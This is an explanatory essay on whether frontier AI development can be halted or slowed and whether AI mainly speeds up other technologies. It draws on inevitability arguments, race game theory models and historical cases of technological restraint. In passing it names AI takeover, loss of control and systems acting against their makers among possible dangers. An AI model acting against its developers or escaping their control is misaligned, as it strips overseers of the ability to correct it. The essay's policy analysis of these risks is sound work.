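# Can AI development be halted, and does AI mainly accelerate other technologies?

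## The two claims and what follows from them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as answering questions, writing software or predicting how a protein folds. Most recent progress has come from large general-purpose models, and people in the field call the most capable models at any given time frontier AI. Researchers and company heads expect these models to bring new medicines, but also new weapons, large-scale job losses, and perhaps systems that nobody can control.

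Some writers respond to the dangers of AI with two claims. The inevitability claim is that somebody will develop advanced AI whatever any person, company or state decides. The acceleration claim is that AI's main effect, for good and ill, is to speed up progress in other technologies. If both are true, it seems to follow that society should put its effort into adapting to what comes. But each claim has a weak and a strong form, and it is easy to defend the weak form and then draw a conclusion that only the strong one supports.

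### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very long series of arithmetic operations whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge body of text, code and images through the network and has it predict each next piece. After each batch of data, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, rewards it for solving problems, and connects it to tools such as a web browser. An AI agent is a system that uses such tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction.

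Training a frontier model takes compute (computing power, counted in arithmetic operations, or FLOP), which comes from many thousands of specialised chips in data centres. It also takes data, methods, and a fairly small pool of staff who know how to make such a large training run work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI build frontier models in the West, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not far behind. Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run the model.

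*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) collects the growth rates behind AI progress as of early 2025. The compute used in notable frontier training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a given amount of compute yields, was improving about threefold a year. Better post-training added perhaps another threefold, according to an informal estimate from Anthropic. Multiplied together, these come to about 40 (the paper's figure is "more than 30x"), so capability was rising as though developers were using 30 or 40 times as much compute each year. GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, wrote grammatical text that meant very little. About four years later, GPT-4 could answer hard questions about science and law. According to the paper, training GPT-4 took 100,000 to a million times as much compute as training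 GPT-2, after adjusting for better algorithms.

The price of AI has fallen just as fast. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these trends, estimated in September 2026 that it was falling 13-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse had given a figure of roughly tenfold eighteen months earlier, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. In October 2026 Epoch AI also estimated that the compute under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. It said the same month that AI could not yet automate AI research.

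### What stopping would involve

Weak inevitability is the view that people can delay advanced AI but cannot forgo it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) hold this view in *The future of AI is already written*, and they run a company that is hiring engineers to bring about full automation. Strong inevitability is the view that delay is futile too. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, described how people move from the weak view to the strong one: "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time". The difference matters in practice because, if making AI safe takes ten years of work, a ten-year delay could be worth nearly everything, even though AI still arrives.

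The kind of stop also matters. A halt stops the development of more capable AI everywhere it could happen, with no fixed end date. A pause is a temporary stop by one developer or many, with a date or condition for restarting. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training in 2026. In a slowdown, development continues, but more slowly than it otherwise would.

Any of these could apply to the training of larger models, to research on methods, or to deployment, and the result depends on which. Suppose governments froze the size of training runs and left the rest alone. At the 2025 rates, better algorithms and post-training would together still produce a ninefold gain each year, which is about 60 per cent of the former pace when measured in orders of magnitude. Such a freeze would therefore slow development, and a halt would have to cover research on methods as well.

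The 60 per cent is probably too high, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* reports that, of the fields it compares, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each at about three- to fourfold a year. It takes the match as a sign that compute matters for finding better methods, but acknowledges that the match cannot show how far researchers could manage without it. MacAskill and Moorhouse, however, expect that once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, technology will develop very rapidly even if compute stops growing and algorithmic gains slow. If they are right, larger training runs would have to stop before that point to prevent the acceleration.

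A ban on deployment lets the developer keep the model, so capability stays the same, but it cuts off the revenue that pays for the next training run. A halt to development could leave every existing model in use. "AI can't be stopped" might therefore mean only that nobody can withdraw the models already released, which is very likely true of the open-weight ones. It might instead mean that nobody can prevent the next, more capable generation, but the existence of the current generation is weak evidence for that.

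### What acceleration would involve

Weak acceleration is the view that AI speeds up research, and strong acceleration is the view that this speedup is most of what matters about AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, comes close to the strong view in *Three Observations* (2025), where he expects much faster scientific progress and says this effect "may surpass everything else". Epoch AI finds the same emphasis in the writings and interviews of Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

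The same Epoch analysis accepts one of the two forms but rejects the other. It agrees that a technology that automated all research and development, and did nothing else, would add at least a few percentage points to yearly economic growth, but not that research would be AI's most valuable use. It estimates that research spending accounts for only about 20 per cent of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and it expects AI to have its largest effect by doing ordinary work across the whole economy.

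This is a good objection to strong acceleration as a claim about economic value, but a weaker one if the claim is about danger. Forethought, in *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, warns that new miracle drugs and new bioweapons could arrive in quick succession, and a bioweapon's importance has little to do with research's share of productivity growth. Anyone who asserts or denies strong acceleration needs to say whether they are measuring it by economic value or by danger.

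If AI speeds up research, it can also speed up AI research. The better AI that results would speed up that research further, a feedback loop that many forecasts depend on. The acceleration claim concerns *other* technologies, but this loop could produce AI systems whose chief danger is what they do themselves. Someone can therefore accept weak acceleration in full and conclude from it that strong acceleration is false.

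### Joy, Kurzweil and the return of an old question

The dispute predates the current technology and started with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in the magazine *Wired*. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. He thought these technologies put mass destruction within reach of small groups, because they would require only knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities. He also expected computers to be powerful enough for intelligent robots by 2030, and suspected that he was helping to build the tools that would replace humans.

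Joy rejected defensive shields because he thought the technologies were too powerful to shield against in the time available, and the shields about as dangerous as the threats. An artificial immune system for the biosphere, for example, might attack the biosphere itself. He proposed "relinquishment" instead, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 later made part of a treaty. He thought verification would be hard but possible. He acknowledged that, because companies rather than government laboratories were developing these technologies, inspection would have to intrude on commercial secrets and private life on an unprecedented scale.

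Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied that autumn in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He agreed about the dangers, but he saw nanotechnology as the outcome of a trend towards miniaturisation across countless separate projects, with no central effort that anyone could shut down. He predicted that a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. He did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment, and otherwise relied on regulators, surveillance and technological "immune" responses. Another reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), dismissed Joy's thoughts on relinquishment as unrealistic.

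That dismissal was still common in December 2022, when Grace observed that even people who feared AI would cause human extinction had mostly refused to consider slowing it down and had worked on making it safe instead. Open calls for a pause, and objections to them, followed within months.

### From the two claims to adaptation

Adaptation means reducing the harm from a given level of AI capability by changing society, without limiting the capability itself. Kurzweil's reply already contains most of the case for relying on it. Written out as premises, the argument runs:

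1. Somebody will develop advanced AI whatever any person, company or state decides (the inevitability claim).
2. Attempts to stop or delay AI therefore gain nothing, and may do harm by holding back only the people who are willing to comply.
3. AI's main effect is to speed up progress in other technologies (the acceleration claim).
4. The main risks of AI are therefore the risks of those technologies, and the same speed-up also produces defences against them.
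5. Society can put the defences in place about as fast as the dangers arrive.
6. So society should manage the risks of AI by adaptation, and should not try to limit its capability.

Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, argued for premise 2 and part of premise 4 in an opinion piece for *The Hill*. He wrote that the people who would heed a call to stop are not the ones who need to be stopped, and that continued development will produce systems that counter the dangerous ones.

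Premise 2 follows only from strong inevitability. If only the weak form is true, people can still delay AI development, and the sensible conclusion might be to do that and also adapt, using the extra years to build defences. Premise 4 likewise needs strong acceleration. If AI also does great harm directly, through systems that act against their makers or through concentrated power, then vaccines and better locks address only part of the problem.

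The two claims do not support premise 5, and the acceleration claim may even count against it. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine the last century with all the same technological change, but with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They argue that if technology speeds up tenfold while human deliberation, elections and treaty negotiations stay at their old pace, these become ten times slower relative to technology. The stronger the acceleration, the more a slowdown would help people trying to adapt, if they could get one.

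Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up, estimating their damage at well under 0.1 per cent of the benefit people get from computers and networks. He conceded that computer viruses seldom kill anyone, but argued that society would respond far more intensely to something that did. He seems right that society would try harder, but it might still fail, and Joy had rejected shields because he doubted they would work.

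### Four positions

Neither claim entails the other. Serious writers have taken positions close to each of the four combinations of accepting or rejecting them.

Kurzweil comes closest to holding both claims. He thought that exponential progress in computing was amplifying both people's creative and destructive powers, and that any company or nation that gave up technological advance would be committing economic suicide. However, he was writing about technology in general, and he allowed for narrow bans.

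Barnett and Erdil accept that AI development can't be halted, but reject the strong form of the claim that AI mainly accelerates other technologies. They wrote *The future of AI is already written* with a third author, and a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, credits them with the Epoch analysis as well. Their two positions are consistent because they think AI is unstoppable due to the money to be made by replacing labour of every kind, and that research adds little to this pressure.

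MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in under ten years, but they think people can influence the pace. The leading country could build a large enough lead to proceed cautiously during the fastest stretch. Governments could require safety testing before release, probably by international agreement so that less careful competitors do not gain an advantage. Developers could also speed up work on algorithms now, which would leave less room for a sudden jump later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also count a takeover by AI systems among the dangers, so they do not fully accept strong acceleration.

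Joy rejects both claims. He believed relinquishment was possible, and he feared that robots would replace humanity, which is a danger from the machines themselves. A technology ethicist writing in Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* also calls the inevitability argument exaggerated, but partly on the ground that AI has not yet made the firms that use it much more productive. The evidence for that was a press report from July 2024, which is too old to be good evidence about the systems of 2026.

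The two claims are logically independent, but evidence about one can still bear on the other. If AI greatly speeds up weapons research, for example, a state that stops while its rivals continue gives up more, so restraint becomes harder to sustain. But discovering this might also frighten governments into an agreement they would otherwise never have considered. It is hard to judge which effect would be stronger without looking at how states and companies behave when a technology offers them a large advantage.

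## Theoretical arguments about whether AI can be stopped

The fullest recent case for inevitability comes from Barnett and colleagues. In their view, physics and economic incentives have already more or less fixed the course of technology. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley: people can put barriers in its way, but the water still gets to the bottom. It would suit them if engineers believed this, since their automation company, Mechanize, is hiring. Their argument has five steps:

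1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions, so they can only come in certain orders. Nobody could build a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, the invention soon follows, and often several people make it independently.
3. Societies that have no contact with each other arrive at the same basic technologies, which suggests that most problems have only one efficient solution.
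4. Bans fail when a technology has no good substitute and gives its adopters quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.
5. AI that can do any job would give such advantages, so somebody will build it.

### Independent inventors

Few people dispute that inventions build on earlier ones, but this only limits how early an invention can come. A technology that was possible in 1900 might still not have been invented until 2000. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that people invent things soon after they become possible.

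The main evidence is how often several people have independently made the same invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminium, without knowing of each other. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. According to the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected all the parallel inventions they could find between 1420 and 1901. Their list had five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway.

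Kelly argues on his blog, The Technium, that if an invention is bound to happen, the people who make it should be interchangeable, and he thinks they are. This is good evidence that a single inventor can't hold a technology back by declining to work on it. Aluminium would still have become cheap if Hall had become a lawyer, and if one AI company closed tomorrow, its competitors would probably soon train the models it had planned.

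But Hall and Héroult both wanted to smelt aluminium, and nobody was trying to stop either of them. Their case is evidence of what happens when many people are free to pursue something they want, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if governments stopped all of them at once. A list of parallel inventions also leaves out everything that people could have invented and didn't.

Critics of inevitability have looked for inventions that people could have made or used much earlier. Grace gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from the mould until 1939. *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago's reply to the Mechanize essay, mentions the mechanical computer that Greek craftsmen built in the second century BC to track the heavens. Nobody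 built anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD.

Neglect alone delayed penicillin by a decade and complex machinery by a millennium, since nobody had banned either. Deliberate obstruction can presumably cause delays too, which counts against strong inevitability, the view that delay is futile. These cases do not count against weak inevitability, because both technologies arrived in the end. We also would not expect an industry as rich and closely watched as AI to overlook a discovery for as long as the ancient world did.

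Barnett and colleagues think AI has followed the usual pattern. They estimate that the compute needed to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later. Drago replies that particular decisions made AI arrive earlier. Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, when secrecy would have been more profitable. Donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT when most of its staff doubted it would succeed. Drago thinks these choices brought general AI decades closer. That figure is little more than a guess, but even if the true number is three or four years, the timing of AI has depended on people's choices.

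### Would history repeat itself?

Barnett and colleagues argue that societies have much less freedom in how they develop than people suppose. Their example is the Aztecs, whose civilisation had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519. Yet both civilisations had irrigation, street grids, the number zero, currency, tax officials and standing armies.

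They also include the wheel among the technologies that separate civilisations invented, but Drago points out that this is only partly true. Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on children's toys but never on carts. Some historians blame the lack of suitable animals, but people can push wheelbarrows. He adds that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states and solved coordination problems in other ways.

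A defender of inevitability could answer that these societies would have got there eventually. Drago responds that the claim is unfalsifiable if it allows unlimited time. This is his most important objection, because it applies to both the weak and strong forms of inevitability. The weak form could still be true, but it is nearly useless for planning until somebody attaches a date to it, since "somebody will build advanced AI eventually" is compatible with both 2030 and 2300.

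The Technium distinguishes two senses in which an invention can be inevitable: it will exist at least once, or it will become common. Engineers built picture phones, for example, long before the public had any use for them. Kelly thinks that every possible invention will exist once, because some tinkerer will eventually build it. Tinkerers can't build a frontier model yet, though falling costs are making it more feasible. A dangerous enough system may cause serious harm even if it is built only once.

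Matt Clancy's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* takes a position between the two camps. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould asked whether evolution would produce similar species if it were rewound and run again, and Clancy asks the same about technology. He thinks the history of technology shows strong path dependence, meaning that where it ends up depends heavily on early accidents. Most inventions combine older ideas, so the number of possible inventions is enormous, and researchers have explored only some of them, rather haphazardly. Those that gain an early lead, often by luck, then attract more attention and money, which puts them further ahead.

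He argues that path dependence also has limits. Perhaps only a small part of that enormous space is useful. The regularities of nature are the same for everyone, and people can probably discover them by many routes. Inventors can also look ahead, which evolution can't. He concludes that people can have a large effect on the timing, sequence and details of technology, but that the major paradigms will probably appear in some form.

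Clancy holds a view close to weak inevitability, but rejects the strong form and leaves room for choice about the kind of AI people build. Barnett and colleagues deny that people have this choice. They argue that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them, because a worker with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms. Drago, whose own company builds AI to assist individuals, expects assistants to stay competitive for a long time. But he based this partly on the poor quality of AI agents in 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

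### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the idea of inevitability more carefully in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his technological completion conjecture, which Grace quotes, he proposes that if scientific and technological development efforts do not "effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

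If governments halted AI research but left the rest of science alone, development efforts in general would not have ceased. The conjecture would still apply, and somebody would eventually reach the capability, perhaps by a route that the governments had not foreseen. Anyone who accepts the conjecture should therefore doubt that a halt limited to AI could last forever. But the conjecture includes no date, so it gives no reason to doubt that a halt could last fifty years. Bostrom also described the familiar complaint that cutting a field's funding is futile because somebody will do the work anyway. According to Grace, he apparently rejected it.

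### How strong is the pull?

Barnett and colleagues accept that regulation has constrained nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal and gas do the same job. They think the real test is whether people can restrain a technology with no substitute, and they count nuclear weapons, the printing press and strong encryption as failures. They don't treat human cloning as a test because its advantages would take decades or centuries to appear.

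Drago objects that the claim has narrowed from saying that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right to saying this only of technologies that give a decisive advantage. He also thinks the narrower claim is circular, because whenever a ban holds, anyone defending the claim can say that the advantage can't have been decisive. This is a fair criticism of the essay, which gives no way to measure advantage independently of whether people adopted the technology.

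Cloning shows why such a measure would be useful. Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability* recalls that the physicist Richard Seed wrote, "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." In February 2001, a magazine cover announced that somebody would clone a human within twelve months. Cloning may well pay off too slowly to be worth the trouble, but that was much easier to see in 2025 than in 2001.

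Grace thinks people treat economic incentives as infinitely strong, when they are finite and depend on what people expect to gain. Nobody makes a machine that spreads caviar on roads, though it would be easy enough, and people around the world avoid eating sand without a treaty. Likewise, she argues, if a certain kind of AI would probably destroy whoever built it, there would be no underlying economic incentive to build it, though people might still do so by mistake.

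This is the strongest objection to weak inevitability because it describes how a technically possible kind of AI might never exist. It depends on the AI being that dangerous, the people able to build it knowing this, and the harm reaching them before the rewards do. Grace accepts that developers may be committed to a mistake, or may care more about a chance at scientific success than about later costs. Her argument also does not apply to safe AI, so if researchers later find a way to make a dangerous design safe, the incentive to build it returns.

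None of this shows that delay is futile, as Barnett and colleagues accept. They urge people to speed up automation because it could bring medical cures to billions of people alive today, and hurrying would be pointless if nobody could affect the timing. Drago notes that people who really believed an outcome was inevitable would not need to recruit for it. This criticism seems right against strong inevitability, but it is too hasty against weak inevitability, because someone can be sure that a railway is coming and still want to build it sooner or own it. The case for strong inevitability has to rest instead on the fear that whoever slows down only lets a rival get ahead.

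### A race between two developers

A small game shows when that fear is justified. The numbers are purely illustrative. Two developers each choose whether to race or to stop. If both stop, each gets 0. If only one races, it wins a prize worth 10, and the developer left behind loses 5. If both race, they get 5 each. Any racing, whether by one developer or by both, brings the same chance of a catastrophe, which costs each of them a further 100. These are the average results when the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent and when it is 20 per cent:

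| Choices | 8% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 each | 0 each |
| One races, one stops | Racer 2, other −13 | Racer −10, other −25 |
| Both race | −3 each | −15 each |

At 8 per cent, a developer gets 2 by racing and 0 by stopping if its rival stops. If its rival races, it gets −3 by racing and −13 by stopping. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up with −3 when they could have had 0 if both had stopped. Promises to stop don't help, because each developer would gain by breaking its promise. A penalty for racing would have to exceed 10 to make stopping the better choice even against a rival that races.

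At 20 per cent, a developer whose rival stops gets −10 by racing and 0 by stopping, so it stops. If the rival races, it gets −15 by racing and −25 by stopping, so it races. The game now has two equilibria, meaning outcomes from which neither developer would gain by departing alone: both race, or both stop. Once both have stopped, neither needs the threat of a penalty to keep it from racing, as long as each is confident that the other won't race.

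How confident a developer must be that its rival will stop depends on the risk of catastrophe. If the rival races, stopping leaves the developer 10 worse off than racing, however high the risk. If the rival stops, the developer gains 100 times the chance of catastrophe, minus 10, by stopping too. Stopping is therefore the better bet when the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the rival stops is more than 10 per cent. A developer who puts the risk at 20 per cent should stop only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to stop. At 40 per cent, it needs to think only that the chance is better than one in four. Below 10 per cent, racing is the better bet even if the rival is certain to stop, and below 5 per cent the two developers would rather race together than stop together.

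Each developer acts on its own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong and may differ from the other's. Suppose one believes the risk is 8 per cent and the other believes it is 20 per cent. The first will race whatever the other does. The second knows this and races too, although it would otherwise have gladly stopped, so the more optimistic developer's estimate determines the outcome for both.

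Much of the disagreement is about which of these games AI resembles. *Against racing to AGI* (Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the usual case for racing as based on a prisoner's dilemma. It rejects that case, partly on the grounds that people overestimate what the winner would gain and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is a trust dilemma, in which both states would rather cooperate but neither wants to cooperate alone. In Grace's own version, which has a 50 per cent chance of doom, the best choice is also to copy the other player.

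### Does more danger stop a race?

In this game, a developer whose rival is already racing gets a payoff 10 higher if it races too, whether the risk of catastrophe is 8 or 80 per cent, because it faces that risk either way.

David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives a similar result in a much more complex model, where whoever deploys AI first takes nearly everything. The harm from a catastrophe falls on the leader and the follower alike, so it cancels out when a developer compares the two positions. Developers then deploy even when they expect to lose by it, and under a wider range of conditions as the possible catastrophe gets worse. Tan concludes that smaller disasters along the way would not deter them either.

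If Tan is right, fear alone won't end a race once it has started. This is the best theoretical support for strong inevitability, but it falls short of the full claim because Tan thinks outside measures could still work, such as making developers liable for unsafe deployment or having the winner share the prize. The result also assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger and that a developer can't influence its rival by stopping. Both assumptions seem doubtful for AI.

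The illustrative game also makes the first assumption. Suppose instead that one racer brings a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and two racers bring 35 per cent, perhaps because each cuts corners to keep up with the other. A developer facing a rival that races now gets −30 by racing and −25 by stopping, so it should stop even alone. In general, stopping alone is better only if the second racer adds more than ten percentage points to the risk.

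Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build this kind of effect into a model of two states. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, and a state that pauses and wins has none. Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty about the technology is at the lower of the two levels the paper tries. Working through the formulas gives two thresholds:

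- If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race.
- If it is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses if it expects the other to do so.
- If it is worse than that, each state pauses whatever the other does.

With more uncertainty about the technology, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Many people would consider human extinction far more than nine times as bad as winning is good, so this result seems to favour pausing very strongly.

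But the formulas treat a pause as a slower, perfectly safe way to develop superintelligence. A state that pauses while an equally matched rival races still has about an 18 per cent chance of winning, and if both pause, one of them still gets superintelligence. The model therefore supports a careful slowdown more than a halt. Two of the paper's authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

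Roussel and colleagues find that when states are unevenly matched, one with a clear lead may pause while the one behind it races to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found the same tendency in people. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also took account of what their opponent had just done. Playing a game in an experiment is very different from running an AI company, but the results are at least evidence that people don't decide based on risk alone.

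### What developers can see

Stopping can influence a rival only if the rival can see it. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". A developer in the 20 per cent game would say the same, though neither statement commits the speaker to anything.

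*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from that exchange. In its model, two firms advance at a steady pace until they choose to stop for good, and the risk of disaster at each moment rises with the level the leading firm has reached. If one firm has stopped, the other keeps going only while the percentage gain in its profits from advancing a little further is larger than the added risk of disaster. A firm that can see its rival therefore knows that if it stops once the added risk exceeds the gain, its rival will stop too, and so neither goes any further. Tan treats the rival's racing as given, which is the main reason the two models reach such different conclusions about a race already under way.

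The more optimistic result requires each firm to see immediately when the other stops and to be sure that the other is rational. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. When firms have little trust that their rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring does not always help, because a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped may be tempted to wait and stop second.

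A firm in that model can never restart, which makes stopping more drastic than a real pause. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms change speed whenever they like, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Danger arises when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, and it remains during a pause until safety catches up. Here they look for equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race:

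- When the hazard is low, the firms race.
- When it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
- When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety is.

Faster safety research and more patient firms make restraint easier to sustain. Hidden progress makes it harder, because a firm that conceals its best AI systems can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The firms in this model care only about their own lost profits, so the model probably understates how much restraint is possible among people who also care about survival.

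All these models have two players, but the real race has more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed. Roussel and colleagues also expect restraint to become harder as the number of states grows. One reason, suggested by the illustrative game, is that each additional developer raises the chance that at least one is an optimist.

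### Beliefs and unilateral restraint

Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay, doubts that AI developers face a coordination problem. In a comment on Nate Sharpe's essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), he argues that extinction would kill the developers along with everyone else, and that the main benefits of AI, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also spread widely. Each company therefore already weighs most of the harms and benefits that matter to society. If companies race, he thinks they do so because they believe the risk is worth taking, and that people who want them to stop disagree with them about the facts.

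Barnett is probably right that beliefs explain much of the racing. But he assumes that coming first is worth little, and in the essay he published five months later, he warns that any nation that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind. The two positions don't flatly contradict each other, because a nation can adopt AI without being first to develop it, but the warning gives states a reason to race that his earlier argument leaves out. His earlier argument is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the future of AI is already written, because if developers race based on what they believe about the risk, evidence that changes their minds could change what they do.

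A change of mind may still not be enough to stop a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the 20 per cent game, both sides likewise race when trust is below one half, even though they understand the danger.

Carl Shulman, another commenter on Sharpe's essay, argues against the United States stopping AI development alone, because that would shrink its lead, and in a close race neither side would have time to spare for safety at the stage when it matters most. He thinks the American and Chinese governments could each restrain their own companies if they took the risk seriously enough, and that advocates should ask for an agreement between the two.

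A commenter called Larks replied that a pause by one country might go better than that. The other country might gain a large enough lead to be careful without losing it. It might feel less hurried and pause as well, or it might slow down because it had been copying the models of the country that paused. Shulman thought the point about copying had some truth, but expected the gap to close anyway. A theoretical model can't settle the disagreement, because the rival's response depends on payoffs and beliefs that the modeller has to assume. Past cases in which one side held back and the other had to decide whether to follow are better evidence.

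## Historical cases of technologies halted, delayed or pursued anyway

Two research projects have collected cases of technological restraint, meaning decisions not to develop or deploy a technology that someone had reason to want. Both were meant to help answer whether anyone could restrain AI. AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. The group gathered candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then chose promising ones to study. In March 2023, Jeffrey Heninger finished studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists about a dozen more cases that the group had not investigated, including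 airships and ozone-depleting chemicals.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has compiled a longer and looser list, which he introduced in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Some of the delays on it were unintended. People had woven cloth for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. Other cases were deliberate choices. Japan's shoguns banned firearms for 250 years, a Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet, and nobody built the ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed. Maas has put the total at about 160 candidates, many of which need much more study.

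### Three technologies that people held back

The geoengineering that Heninger studied would spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Until 2006, climate scientists treated the subject as taboo and published one or two papers a year on it. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent journal editor, broke the taboo, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 a year. Most climate scientists still opposed the idea in 2023, which made funding scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against any outdoor experiment.

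Charlie Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023) describes how two of those experiments ended, though he spent only a few hours on each case and has taken part in AI protests himself. Harvard researchers planned a rehearsal in northern Sweden that would have released no particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, an indigenous organisation, demanded that they cancel it, and about a month later the project's advisory committee put it on hold. A British team cancelled an earlier experiment in 2012, perhaps partly because of public opposition, but its lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent. Some small releases have still gone ahead. An American start-up released a few grams of sulphur per balloon flight in Mexico, and an independent researcher in Britain twice released particles in secret, using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

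However, nobody could collect the trillions. AI Impacts estimates that a large country's net gain would be roughly $10 billion a year, between a thousandth and a hundredth of the worldwide benefit. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same cost or less, and an oil company would gain little or nothing.

Only some countries have restrained nuclear power. American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, according to Heninger at AI Impacts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. Heninger is unsure whether anti-nuclear activists intended this or whether the regulator simply had no reason to care if anyone built a plant. He estimates that replacing coal with cheaper nuclear power for a fifth of American electricity would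 save $16 billion a year and prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year from air pollution. Replacing natural gas instead would save almost no money and prevent about 2,000 early deaths a year.

Voters and politicians blocked nuclear power in some European countries. Italians rejected it in a referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, and 94 per cent of voters rejected a revival in 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. Germany decided to close its plants that year. AI Impacts cites an estimate that, each year, closing half of them added $3.4 billion in operating costs and climate damage, caused 1,100 deaths, and saved $0.2 billion in waste and accident risk. But France still gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, and China and India are each building ten or more.

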